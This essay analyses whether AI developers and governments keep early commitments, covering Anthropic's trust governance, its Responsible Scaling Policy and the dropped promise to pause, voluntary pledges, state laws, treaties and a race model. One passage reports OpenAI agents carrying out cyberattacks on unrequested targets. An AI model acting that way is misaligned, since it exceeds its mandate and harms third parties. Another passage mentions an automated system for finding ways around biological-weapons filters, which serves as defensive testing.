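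The trust has no end date, but others can limit or change its power. *Anthropic上市在即* (凤凰网, 2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that a committee of the board can reject the trust's choice for one of its four seats and put the decision to a vote of employees. The committee can do the same if the trust removes that director without alleging misconduct. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, sits on the committee. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. A likely reason is that the founders decide three of the seven seats and, with the employees' help, could keep the trust from filling a fourth as it wished, leaving the trust sure of only three.

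Even before the share sale, directors chosen by the trust did not hold a majority of the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the charter then in force, found that one of the four board seats the trust fills had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and under that charter the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

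Changing the trust's rights is harder than leaving a seat empty. Under the same charter, converting the trust's special share into an ordinary one required the consent of the trust and large majorities of several classes of shareholders. But Anthropic had said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' agreement. loops inferred that this mechanism was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October. The company presented the mechanism as a safeguard in case the trust worked badly. This is a reasonable precaution with an untried institution, but it also gives shareholders a way to remove the trust if it becomes inconvenient.

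The trustees choose their own successors and serve renewable one-year terms. In October they were a global health executive, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, a national security specialist and a physicist, and one seat was vacant. Mowshowitz sees them as a body more for good governance than for AI safety. They influence decisions, including those about Anthropic's safety policy, mainly through the directors they elect.

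This structure is better protected against shareholders than OpenAI's was, but OpenAI changed under pressure from employees who could leave and investors who could withhold money, not because of shareholders' votes. Anthropic also depends on both groups. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company owes about $70.7 billion in contract payments due in the year from October 2026, out of roughly $900 billion in total commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Several suppliers are also shareholders. They have no general votes, but their contracts affect when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it misses a payment.

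Anthropic kept about $117 billion from the share sale, enough to cover that first year without raising more. Zinner adds that the suppliers' contractual rights are not evidence that any of them has pressured the company. The trust has not yet faced a publicly known decision in which following the mission would cost Anthropic money it could not easily replace.

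## Did AI developers keep their promises to stop at dangerous capabilities?

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if it could not make its AI models safe enough before they became dangerous. It met the first set of requirements under that promise in May 2025. In February 2026, before it reached the next set, it dropped the promise to pause.

Anthropic was the first frontier developer (a company that trains AI models among the most capable in existence) to publish such a policy, and many others copied it. These policies are probably the AI industry's clearest examples of early commitment, because the companies wrote them about models that nobody had built yet.

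### How if-then commitments work

An if-then commitment is a promise to apply stated protections, or to stop, if an AI model reaches a stated capability. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. He imagines someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months to spare, but no relevant expertise. A model crosses the "tripwire" if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may then release the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice. It must also protect the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, well enough that terrorists would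 be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that can't do both must not release the model or even store it. In practice, such a developer would have to pause development once tests showed that a model was getting close to the tripwire.

Developers can't directly test whether a model has reached the capability at which they promised to stop, since that would mean asking novices to build weapons. They mostly use easier tests, such as exam questions in biology. A model that does badly on these is unlikely to be much use to a terrorist, but one that does well may still fail to guide a novice through months of laboratory work. Once models began to pass these tests, developers could no longer tell from the results whether a model was dangerous.

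Karnofsky presented the early timing as an advantage. People who think dangerous AI is imminent can support an if-then commitment because they expect it to bring protections soon, while those who think it is decades away can support it because they expect it to require little more than testing. As with the windfall clause, agreeing is easy while the conditions that would require a large sacrifice seem remote.

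In his primer, he warned that nobody should expect voluntary commitments to stop companies "from racing toward large commercial opportunities", and that the framework would eventually need regulation and probably international coordination. He also suggested an escape clause that would let a company stop complying if a less careful developer was close to building more capable models.

### Anthropic's pledge and its escape clause

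Anthropic called its version the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely based on the safety levels of biological laboratories. Anthropic defined ASL-2, for the models of the time, and ASL-3, for more dangerous ones, in detail. It left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it couldn't yet tell what much more capable models would require.

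As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* described the company's pledge as a public promise not to train or release a model able to cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

But the pledge was always conditional. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how the conditions changed. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to prevent it. The second version, in effect from October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any other developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then make a serious effort to persuade the US government to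 regulate.

Under the 2023 clause, Anthropic could relax its commitments only if there was a bad actor and a disaster was approaching. The 2024 clause lowered the requirement to a competitor less careful than Anthropic, which would very likely exist in a race among several developers. OpenAI added a similar clause to its own framework in April 2025. From then on, two of the leading developers could each cite lapses by the other, or by a third company, as grounds for relaxing their own commitments.

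Anthropic put the clause in a footnote, and many people thought the pledge was binding. Williams and Freund say the company failed to correct that impression.

### The first threshold

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections as a precaution. It had no proof that its newest model could help a novice build a weapon, but it could no longer argue convincingly that the model couldn't. The protections included classifiers, which are programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers for dangerous content, along with tighter security for the model's weights.

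When Anthropic (2026) announced the later rewrite, it counted this as a success because the need to meet the ASL-3 standard had pushed it to build increasingly accurate classifiers at a reasonable cost to the business. Karnofsky, who had joined the company by then, thought Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to misuse without this policy or a very similar one. Strong protection required work from many departments with other priorities, and a published goal gave staff a reason to insist on that work.

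This is some of the best evidence that an early commitment changed what an AI company did. It comes from people with an interest in the policy's reputation, but the mechanism is specific and believable. The test was mild, however, because Anthropic could release the model while keeping its promise, and so had little to gain from breaking it.

Anthropic also changed the standard about a week before its protections took effect. Version 2.2, effective 14 May, excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. This may have been a clarification, since Anthropic's staff had disagreed about whether the earlier wording covered such insiders, but the company settled the question in its own favour.

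### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026. In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic said it had expected that a model crossing a capability threshold would be a clear cause for alarm. It had expected to apply stricter safeguards in response, and it had expected the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act as well.

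The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. By 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But those tests couldn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, and the results were still unclear. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. This uncertainty will make it hard for a company to convince a government that its model is dangerous.

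Governments moved slowly. Anthropic had hoped that concern would grow as models improved, but American policy shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth.

Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the later requirements alone. Under the old policy, it envisaged protecting model weights from the most capable states at higher levels. It cited a RAND report which found that security strong enough to stop the best-equipped attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

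Anthropic's argument for dropping the promise in 2026 was about competition. If it paused and others didn't, it would fall behind, less careful companies would lead, and it would lose much of its ability to do safety research. This is a real problem, but Anthropic knew about it in 2023, which is why the policy had an escape clause. Most of the argument was therefore available when Anthropic made the promise. The difference in 2026 was that the company expected to soon reach the thresholds at which the promise would be hard to keep.

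### The incentive not to look

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave another reason for it. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have badly damaged Anthropic, since the policy would then have required a slowdown or a pause. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models fell short of the threshold, or that the safeguards would be ready in time. He did not think the company had made any unreasonable judgments, but he wanted to remove that pressure.

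The more drastic the consequence of crossing a threshold, the more evidence a company will demand before it admits that a model has crossed it. Suppose a company's evaluators think there is a 40% chance that a new model has crossed one. If the company would then have to add filters that cost $50 million, it can afford to act as if the model has crossed it, much as Anthropic did in 2025. If it would have to halt training for a year and lose $10 billion, managers will want to be far more certain, and ambiguous tests will give them plenty of reasons to doubt.

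Nuclear agreements partly address this problem by having inspectors from another country or an international agency count the uranium. Anthropic promised to act on a finding that only Anthropic could make. That is a good reason to let outsiders judge when a model has crossed a threshold. It is a weaker reason to remove the consequence of crossing it, because that makes the company's reports more honest only by having less depend on them.

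### Can a company break a promise that it may rewrite?

Critics of the change argue that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can rewrite a promise whenever the promise becomes inconvenient. They say the 2023 pledge was valuable only because it would bind Anthropic when Anthropic would rather not be bound, and that a sceptic would have predicted its removal as that time approached. Some also complain that Anthropic gained trust, and perhaps staff, from a pledge that it let people misunderstand.

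Karnofsky concedes that people could easily have concluded that Anthropic was binding itself in advance, and that the company was responsible for that impression. But he denies that Anthropic could change the policy at will, since the new version he began pushing for in February 2025 took a year of hard work. He wants people to ask whether a revision is an improvement, without presuming that any loosening is dishonourable. More fundamentally, he argues that nobody knew enough in 2023 to write good rules for 2026, so a rigid promise may force a company to spend its effort on the wrong protections, or to pause when pausing would only help its rivals.

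He is probably right that the old rules were badly designed. But a year of internal debate is a small obstacle to abandoning them, and no regulator, court or other company had to agree. If the difficulty was not knowing the future, Anthropic could have retained a promise to pause and let an independent body decide when the promise applied.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but became more favourable as they studied it. They thought Anthropic had three choices: pause and fall behind; keep the promise and use the escape clause when the time came, which would tempt it to understate the extra risk from its own models; or drop the promise openly and offer something else. They preferred the third, partly because they had never thought a pause likely.

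Their doubts are substantial, though. Without the pledge, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because doing so would attract less attention. A pause would also have been a convincing sign that the company thought the danger was real, which a published report is not. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises but not the new disclosures. They also argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for it.

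The result was a mixture of old promises, weaker ones and new duties to publish.

| Part of the policy | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 protections for chemical and biological risks | In force since May 2025 | Kept, whatever competitors do |
| Pause if safeguards are not ready | Promised, with an escape clause | Removed |
| Security against theft by hostile states | Required at higher thresholds | Recommended for the whole industry |
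| A case that risks are acceptable once a model can replace a junior researcher | Required | Removed, with a similar recommendation for the industry at a higher threshold |
| A compliance officer and an anonymous channel for staff | Required | Kept |
| Reports on overall risk every three to six months | None | Required |
| A public list of safety goals | None | Required, but the goals are not binding |

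Anthropic kept every protection it had already built but dropped or softened promises about protections it had not built. It also agreed to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they were clearly better and cost about the same. That promise is useful but would require little sacrifice.

The published goals have had some effect. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists one that the company met in October, three months early, by building an automated system to find ways around its biological weapons filters. The system was intended to do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders Anthropic pays for the same work. The early completion is consistent with Karnofsky's argument that ambitious but achievable targets would motivate staff better than impossible ones, although Anthropic chose the target, set the date and judged the result itself.

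Anthropic has also kept revising the policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. The company described the changes in version 3.1 as minor. Frequent small corrections may well improve the rules, but they also make it hard for outsiders to track what Anthropic has promised.

### The next threshold arrived within nine months

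One of the thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. In version 3.0, a model reaches it if it can compress two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The old policy used the same measure for its highest research threshold, at which Anthropic expected to need security that could stop state-backed thieves.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told American regulators in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that Anthropic based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that the filing is consistent with a technical report Anthropic had published the day before, which stated that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

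By the test in the first section, a rewritten promise fails once the party does what it had originally promised not to do. It isn't clear that Anthropic has done so. The old pledge applied to actual models, and the company believes that none it has released crosses the threshold. It had also revised the threshold's wording since February. But it now expects to build models that do cross the threshold, and version 3.0 then commits it only to pursue the relevant goals on its public list. Anthropic removed the promise to pause less than nine months before announcing that it had reached a point where keeping the promise might have required a large sacrifice.

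The announcement also supports Karnofsky's point about incentives. Anthropic declared this threshold early, based on a forecast, once a declaration no longer meant a pause. The new policy may not fully explain this, because a company selling shares also has legal reasons to be candid about risks.

### Promises made to governments

AI companies have made other promises at the request of governments. In July 2023 seven companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House, and nine more joined over the following year. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities before release, protecting unreleased weights and helping users identify AI-generated content. These were not early commitments in the strict sense, because the companies could already do most of what they promised, but they show how well companies keep promises that nobody enforces.

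In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed scoring guide for each of the eight commitments and graded all sixteen companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

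The companies that scored zero may have had good security and chosen not to describe it. A high score doesn't prove good conduct either, since a company can earn points for publishing a policy that it follows badly. But the public had no way to tell whether most of the companies were keeping their promise to protect model weights. If-then commitments depend heavily on that promise, because a thief who copies a model's weights can remove its safeguards.

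In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to explain how they would stay below them. They said they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. They were to publish their plans by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

Williams and Freund count twelve companies with published safety frameworks in early 2026, including Anthropic. Even if all twelve signed the Seoul commitments, at least four of the sixteen signatories had not published a framework a year after the deadline. The count also doesn't measure whether companies follow their frameworks, which is much harder than writing them. The strongest Seoul promise is weaker than it sounds, because each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether it has crossed them. Anthropic signed it and has since removed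 the matching promise from its own policy, with no formal consequence.

The approach had changed little by September 2026, when President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, and it too is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

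### Slowing down after the capability arrived

By the middle of 2026, many people inside the companies wanted help to slow down. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July, eventually had 1,386 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. They warned that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results.

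The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but did not promise to slow down themselves. They explained that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Three years earlier, Anthropic had published a policy that seemed to promise to stop unilaterally.

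Amodei went further that autumn in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators continuing access, much like that of employees, so they could check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. It left limits on the pace of progress to agreement among companies and governments. Anthropic's share-sale documents contained the same position, according to Mowshowitz.

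Amodei also argued that the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He thought an extra year or two would be far more valuable now. If he is right, a delay is most valuable when it comes late. Developers can still commit to one early, through an if-then commitment that takes effect later. But by the time Amodei thought a delay would be valuable, Anthropic no longer had such a commitment.

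On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend) and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

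Anthropic also began experimenting with waiting periods. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making later models more capable.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, as Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because only one training run stops, while researchers keep working with the models they have and most of the progress continues.

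| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait after each new model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These median estimates come from very wide ranges and assume that developers keep up the waiting periods for as long as progress is rapid. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both estimates rest on one model, so their agreement is little evidence that the model is right. Even so, none of these delays is close to the year or two Amodei hoped for.

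In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) recalled comparing AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. After seeing the 14-day offer, he thought 85 would have been more accurate. Lifland thought the steps were helpful but far too small, and wanted an immediate pause in AI research while the United States sought an international deal.

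The six-week delay could use up a large part of Anthropic's lead, which may last only a few months, but it gives researchers only a small part of the time they would need to make very powerful AI safe. It shows that a company may hold back after a capability arrives, even without a promise to do so. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and could have chosen not to delay at all. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely.

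### From voluntary frameworks to legal duties

Anthropic takes some credit for new laws that require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, and Williams and Freund agree that the voluntary policies served as a foundation for those laws. Laying that foundation was always one of Karnofsky's aims. Legislators find it easier to require something that companies already do.

Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents, and the state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. In 2023, it was not illegal for a company to ignore its own framework.

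But the law lets developers decide most of what goes into their frameworks. It doesn't require a promise to pause, and a developer may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version within 30 days and explains the change. The law would therefore have allowed Anthropic's February revision. Anthropic also keeps a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties, so it can promise more in its voluntary policy than it is legally bound to do.

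New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. The legislature first passed a version that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislators later agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's.

The European Union comes closest to imposing a legal duty to stop. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and since August 2026 regulators have been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which commits them to define in advance what level of risk they will accept and to go ahead with a model only if it stays within that level. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, but Meta refused. The weakness is again that each company proposes its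 own level, although European regulators can now challenge its judgement.

None of these laws gives an American official clear power to stop a company from training a model that the company considers safe enough. In his November essay, Amodei called for Congress to let the government block the release of dangerous models, as well as their training or use inside companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomed Amodei's view that federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

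## How can leaving be made costly before anyone wants to leave?

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause without needing any outsider's consent, and Google did the same with its promise about weapons. Both promises were easy to drop because nobody had made them harder to abandon while they were new, when the companies still had little to gain from breaking them.

Governments and companies have tried to discourage leaving by slowing down the exit, tying benefits to staying, and giving away the profits of leaving in advance. Researchers have also modelled what happens when rivals or regulators can punish a breach. All of these methods have weaknesses, and there is a serious argument that making exit too hard can backfire.

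### Notice periods and the return of landmines

A country may leave the NPT if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must explain those events to the other members and the UN Security Council three months in advance, but nobody has to accept its reasons. The 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines requires six months' notice. A member that is at war when the six months end remains bound until the war is over.

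A notice period gives other countries time to bargain or prepare, but it helps less if the departing country can do most of the work before giving notice. Suppose a bomb takes a year to build, and the treaty allows the first nine months of work, such as enriching uranium under inspection. The country can finish that work, give three months' notice, and complete the bomb three months after the treaty stops binding it, so other governments get six months' warning of a project that took 15 months.

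The landmine convention recently had a large test when five members withdrew. It opened with 122 signatures in December 1997, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland joined between 2003 and 2012, when a Russian attack seemed unlikely. Russia never joined. Three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, all five decided that they might need mines to defend their borders and gave notice between June and August 2025. The last withdrawal, Poland's, took effect on 20 February 2026. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in.

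The countries could already make or buy mines when they joined, so these were not early commitments. But they do show that a notice period can delay withdrawal without preventing it once a threat appears. All five governments followed the rules, waited six months and left.

Finland lost more time because it had destroyed about a million mines after joining the landmine ban. It announced its withdrawal in April 2025. *Finland's Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push* (Zaghloul, 2026) reports that it now plans to buy a million new mines for €100 million, with contracts expected by late 2027 and production starting in 2028. Destroying the old stock will therefore have delayed Finland by nearly three years, but it didn't make leaving expensive. *Finland plans to exit landmine ban and raise defence budget* (Helsinki Times, 2025) reports that Finland promised another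 €3 billion for defence on the day it announced its exit. The new mines will cost about a thirtieth of that.

Leaving has also made it harder for Finland to work with its allies. Sweden is still a member of the convention and interprets it strictly. A Swedish defence research agency has warned that Swedish forces cannot plan or operate alongside Finnish mines, and that Swedish soldiers serving with NATO forces in the region could face legal risks. Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI says that Finland’s mine reintroduction creates legal hurdles for Swedish forces* (2026) reported the warning ten months after Finland left. Difficulties like these deter a government from leaving only if it knows about them beforehand and cares enough.

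The wartime rule is much stricter. Ukraine, which joined the convention in 2006, could not lawfully leave while it was fighting Russia, but in 2025 it declared that it had "suspended" the convention for the rest of the war. Canada, the UN and legal experts say the convention does not allow this, according to Global Rift. The rule kept Ukraine formally a member but did not make it accept the ban when the ban seemed most dangerous to it.

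### Reactors in exchange for restraint

A promise is harder to break if whoever made it would lose something they have come to depend on. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had no nuclear power plants and could not enrich uranium. It wanted reactors, and had said in a 2008 policy paper that it would buy fuel abroad instead of making its own.

The United States turned that policy into a legal duty. The two governments signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in January 2009, then reopened it, mainly to add an explicit ban. The final text, in U.S. Congress' *Agreement for Cooperation* (2009), forbids the UAE from enriching uranium on its territory and from reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. No country had accepted such a duty in a U.S. nuclear cooperation agreement before, and nonproliferation specialists came to call it the "gold standard".

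In return, the UAE can buy American reactors, fuel and components. If it seriously violates the ban, the United States may stop cooperating, demand the return of what it has supplied, and end the agreement on 90 days' notice. The United States would have to pay fair market value for anything it took back, so the UAE would lose the use of the equipment but recover some of its cost.

The UAE's promise is much harder to leave than the NPT. The agreement lasts 30 years and has no clause that lets the UAE withdraw early. After it expires, the ban continues as long as supplied material or equipment remains in the country, unless both governments agree these are no longer usable for relevant nuclear work.

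Breaking the agreement would also hurt the UAE more now than in 2009, when it would have lost only its plans for reactors. Since then, a South Korean-led consortium has built four reactors at Barakah, which supply about a quarter of the country's electricity. Working reactors would be hard to send back, but the UAE would have to worry about fuel and spare parts. The country has grown richer, which can weaken a promise, but the reactors give it a new reason to keep its partners.

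The UAE's agreement not to enrich uranium is an early commitment, and the UAE has kept it. But the country had already decided against enrichment before it signed, so its record doesn't show how much the agreement restrained it.

### What the Saudi deal means for the UAE

The agreement also protects the UAE if a neighbour later gets a better deal. The United States confirmed that the UAE's terms would be "no less favorable in scope and effect" than those it gives any other Middle Eastern country without nuclear weapons. This makes it safer to be the first to accept strict terms. But a single more generous agreement with another country in the region could weaken the UAE's, which is the strictest.

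In July 2026 the United States signed a nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia. The Arms Control Association (2026), an American research and advocacy group, reviewed the published documents and found much looser terms.

| | UAE, 2009 | Saudi Arabia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | Forbidden on UAE territory | Possible after a two-year joint study, if both governments agree in writing |
| Highest level of enrichment | None | 5% at first, then up to 20% after a second study |
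| Additional Protocol, which widens inspectors' access | Required before any American exports | Not required; extra inspections only at sites that the deal covers |

The Saudi agreement came with two confidential letters, so some of its terms are still secret. The Wall Street Journal has reported that Saudi Arabia could pursue enrichment without American help after ten years if the study goes against an American-built plant. *The US-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, notes that a large reactor takes at least seven years to build. Saudi Arabia would have little use for its own fuel until its first reactor was running, and a ten-year ban could therefore end soon after it needed any.

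More flexible terms for a neighbour do not by themselves release the UAE from its promise. The clause gives the UAE only a right to full details of the better terms and to consultations about "the possibility of amending" its own. Any amendment needs American consent, and a refusal isn't one of the violations that would allow the UAE to end the agreement. This is weaker than the right to renegotiate that Nour Eid, a researcher quoted in DW's *US-Saudi nuclear deal* (2026), says the UAE reserved. The Arms Control Association also thinks the UAE could renegotiate.

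The United States could also argue that it has not given Saudi Arabia better terms on enrichment, since it has agreed only to a study and could still refuse enrichment afterward. The UAE could fairly reply that under its own agreement, even enrichment that both governments approve must take place outside the UAE. The difference over inspections is clearer still, since the UAE had to accept the Additional Protocol and Saudi Arabia does not have to.

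The UAE's case will be stronger once the Saudi agreement takes effect. On 3 December, AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) forecast that this would happen later that month. Even then, the White House says cooperation will go ahead only if Saudi Arabia joins the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. According to Steptoe, President Trump also said that Saudi Arabia must give up enrichment permanently. Neither condition is in the agreement's text. If Saudi Arabia accepted a permanent ban, the UAE would lose its main complaint. The incoming Democratic Congress could also make the deal hard to carry out.

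So the UAE is still bound, but it has gained a bargaining position. It may not want to enrich uranium at all. Eid thinks its nuclear programme was always more about the prestige of being the first Arab country with nuclear power than about military ambitions. The UAE could use the Saudi terms to ask for something else.

This device's weakness is that it depends on the supplier as much as on the country that gave up enrichment. In 2009 the United States offered cooperation in exchange for a strong promise. By 2026 it wanted to sell reactors and keep Saudi Arabia from turning to Russia or China, so it offered cooperation in exchange for a weaker one. As in the payoff example in the first section, a party that can get the full benefit from a weak promise has no reason to make a strong one, and other countries in the region will have noticed this.

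### Giving the windfall to charity

British building societies, which are savings and mortgage lenders owned by their customers, tried to remove the temptation instead of adding a penalty. Over many decades they built up large reserves that no individual member could withdraw. But if members voted to turn the society into a bank, or sell it to one, they would receive shares or cash.

When the Halifax became a bank in 1997, about 7.5 million members received free shares, typically worth well over £1,000 per member. Speculators, whom the newspapers called carpetbaggers, opened accounts at the remaining building societies, hoping for another payout. Several societies responded by raising their minimum deposits or turning new savers away.

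In November 1997 Nationwide, the largest remaining building society, began requiring new members to sign over to charity any windfall from a conversion. Many other societies adopted similar rules. Newcomers who wanted only a savings account had little reason to object, because they were giving up a payout that might never come. Speculators no longer stood to gain by joining.

In a hypothetical society, a conversion would release £1 billion to a million members, or £1,000 each. If 400,000 of them joined before the rule and 600,000 afterwards, the newer members would get nothing and their £600 million would go to charity. The older members could still gain £1,000 each, but they would have only 40% of the votes. Conversion generally needed support from three-quarters of the savers who voted, so the older members would have to persuade many of the newer ones, who had nothing to gain.

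The protection is therefore weak at first and grows as new members replace old ones. In July 1998, eight months after the rule began, Nationwide's members only narrowly rejected a proposal to convert. In 1999 members of another society, Bradford & Bingley, voted for conversion against their directors' advice, and it became a bank the following year. At some societies the assignment also lapsed after five years, which deterred quick speculation but left longer-standing members just as tempted to vote for conversion.

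No building society has turned itself into a bank since Bradford & Bingley. The charity rule probably helped, but it wasn't the only cause. The directors of societies that adopted it generally wanted to stay independent and opposed conversion in other ways too. The 2008 financial crisis then made conversion look much less attractive. The British government had to nationalise Bradford & Bingley's mortgage business and Northern Rock, another former building society.

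OpenAI's profit cap worked on a similar principle, but its nonprofit, which had nearly the same directors as the company, gave up its claim. The charity that stood to receive Nationwide's windfalls was independent of the society and had no reason to help it convert on easier terms. A windfall is better protected if different people run the organisation that promised it and the one that would receive it.

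Charitable assignment also leaves some temptations in place. The directors of a converted society could expect higher pay and share options, and a bank that wanted to buy the society could still profit. A military secret or a lead in AI would be even harder to give away in advance, because much of its value comes from others not having it.

### Punishing developers who break their word

If nobody can remove the prize, outsiders can try to make cheating a poor way to win it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) presents a mathematical model of when this would work.

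Two developers race to complete an average of 100 steps and win a prize, B. A safe developer pays a small cost at each step and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one avoids that cost and moves faster, at speed s. If an unsafe developer wins, then with probability p a disaster destroys everything it has gained.

In a long enough race for a large prize, the small costs and revenues along the way hardly matter. Two safe developers split the prize. Two unsafe ones also split it, but they finish s times sooner and each risks losing its share. The developers are therefore better off as a group if both are safe whenever

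s(1 − p) < 1.

However, an unsafe developer that races a safe one wins the whole prize. A developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe will choose safety only if

3s(1 − p) < 1.

The factor of three arises because an unsafe developer can win the whole prize against a safe rival or half of it against an unsafe one, while a safe developer gets half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. If unsafe work is 50% faster, developers choose safety on their own when the chance of disaster is above about 78%. Below about 33%, taking risks is better even for the group. Between those figures, both developers would be better off if both worked safely, but competition pushes them to take risks.

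The model shows two problems with punishing all unsafe work. Punishment that is powerful and easy to impose also suppresses risk-taking that would benefit the group, and a regulator may not know the true risk until it is too late. When punishment places a heavy burden on the punisher, much of the unsafe work in the middle range continues.

Han and colleagues instead let developers choose whether to sign a mutual safety pledge. The pledge takes effect only if both rivals sign, and only a developer that signs and then cheats can be punished. They simulated a population of 100 developers, who mostly copied whichever strategies did best. Some developers signed and kept their word, some signed and cheated, and some refused to sign. Others signed, kept their word and punished cheats, but took risks themselves if their rival refused to sign.

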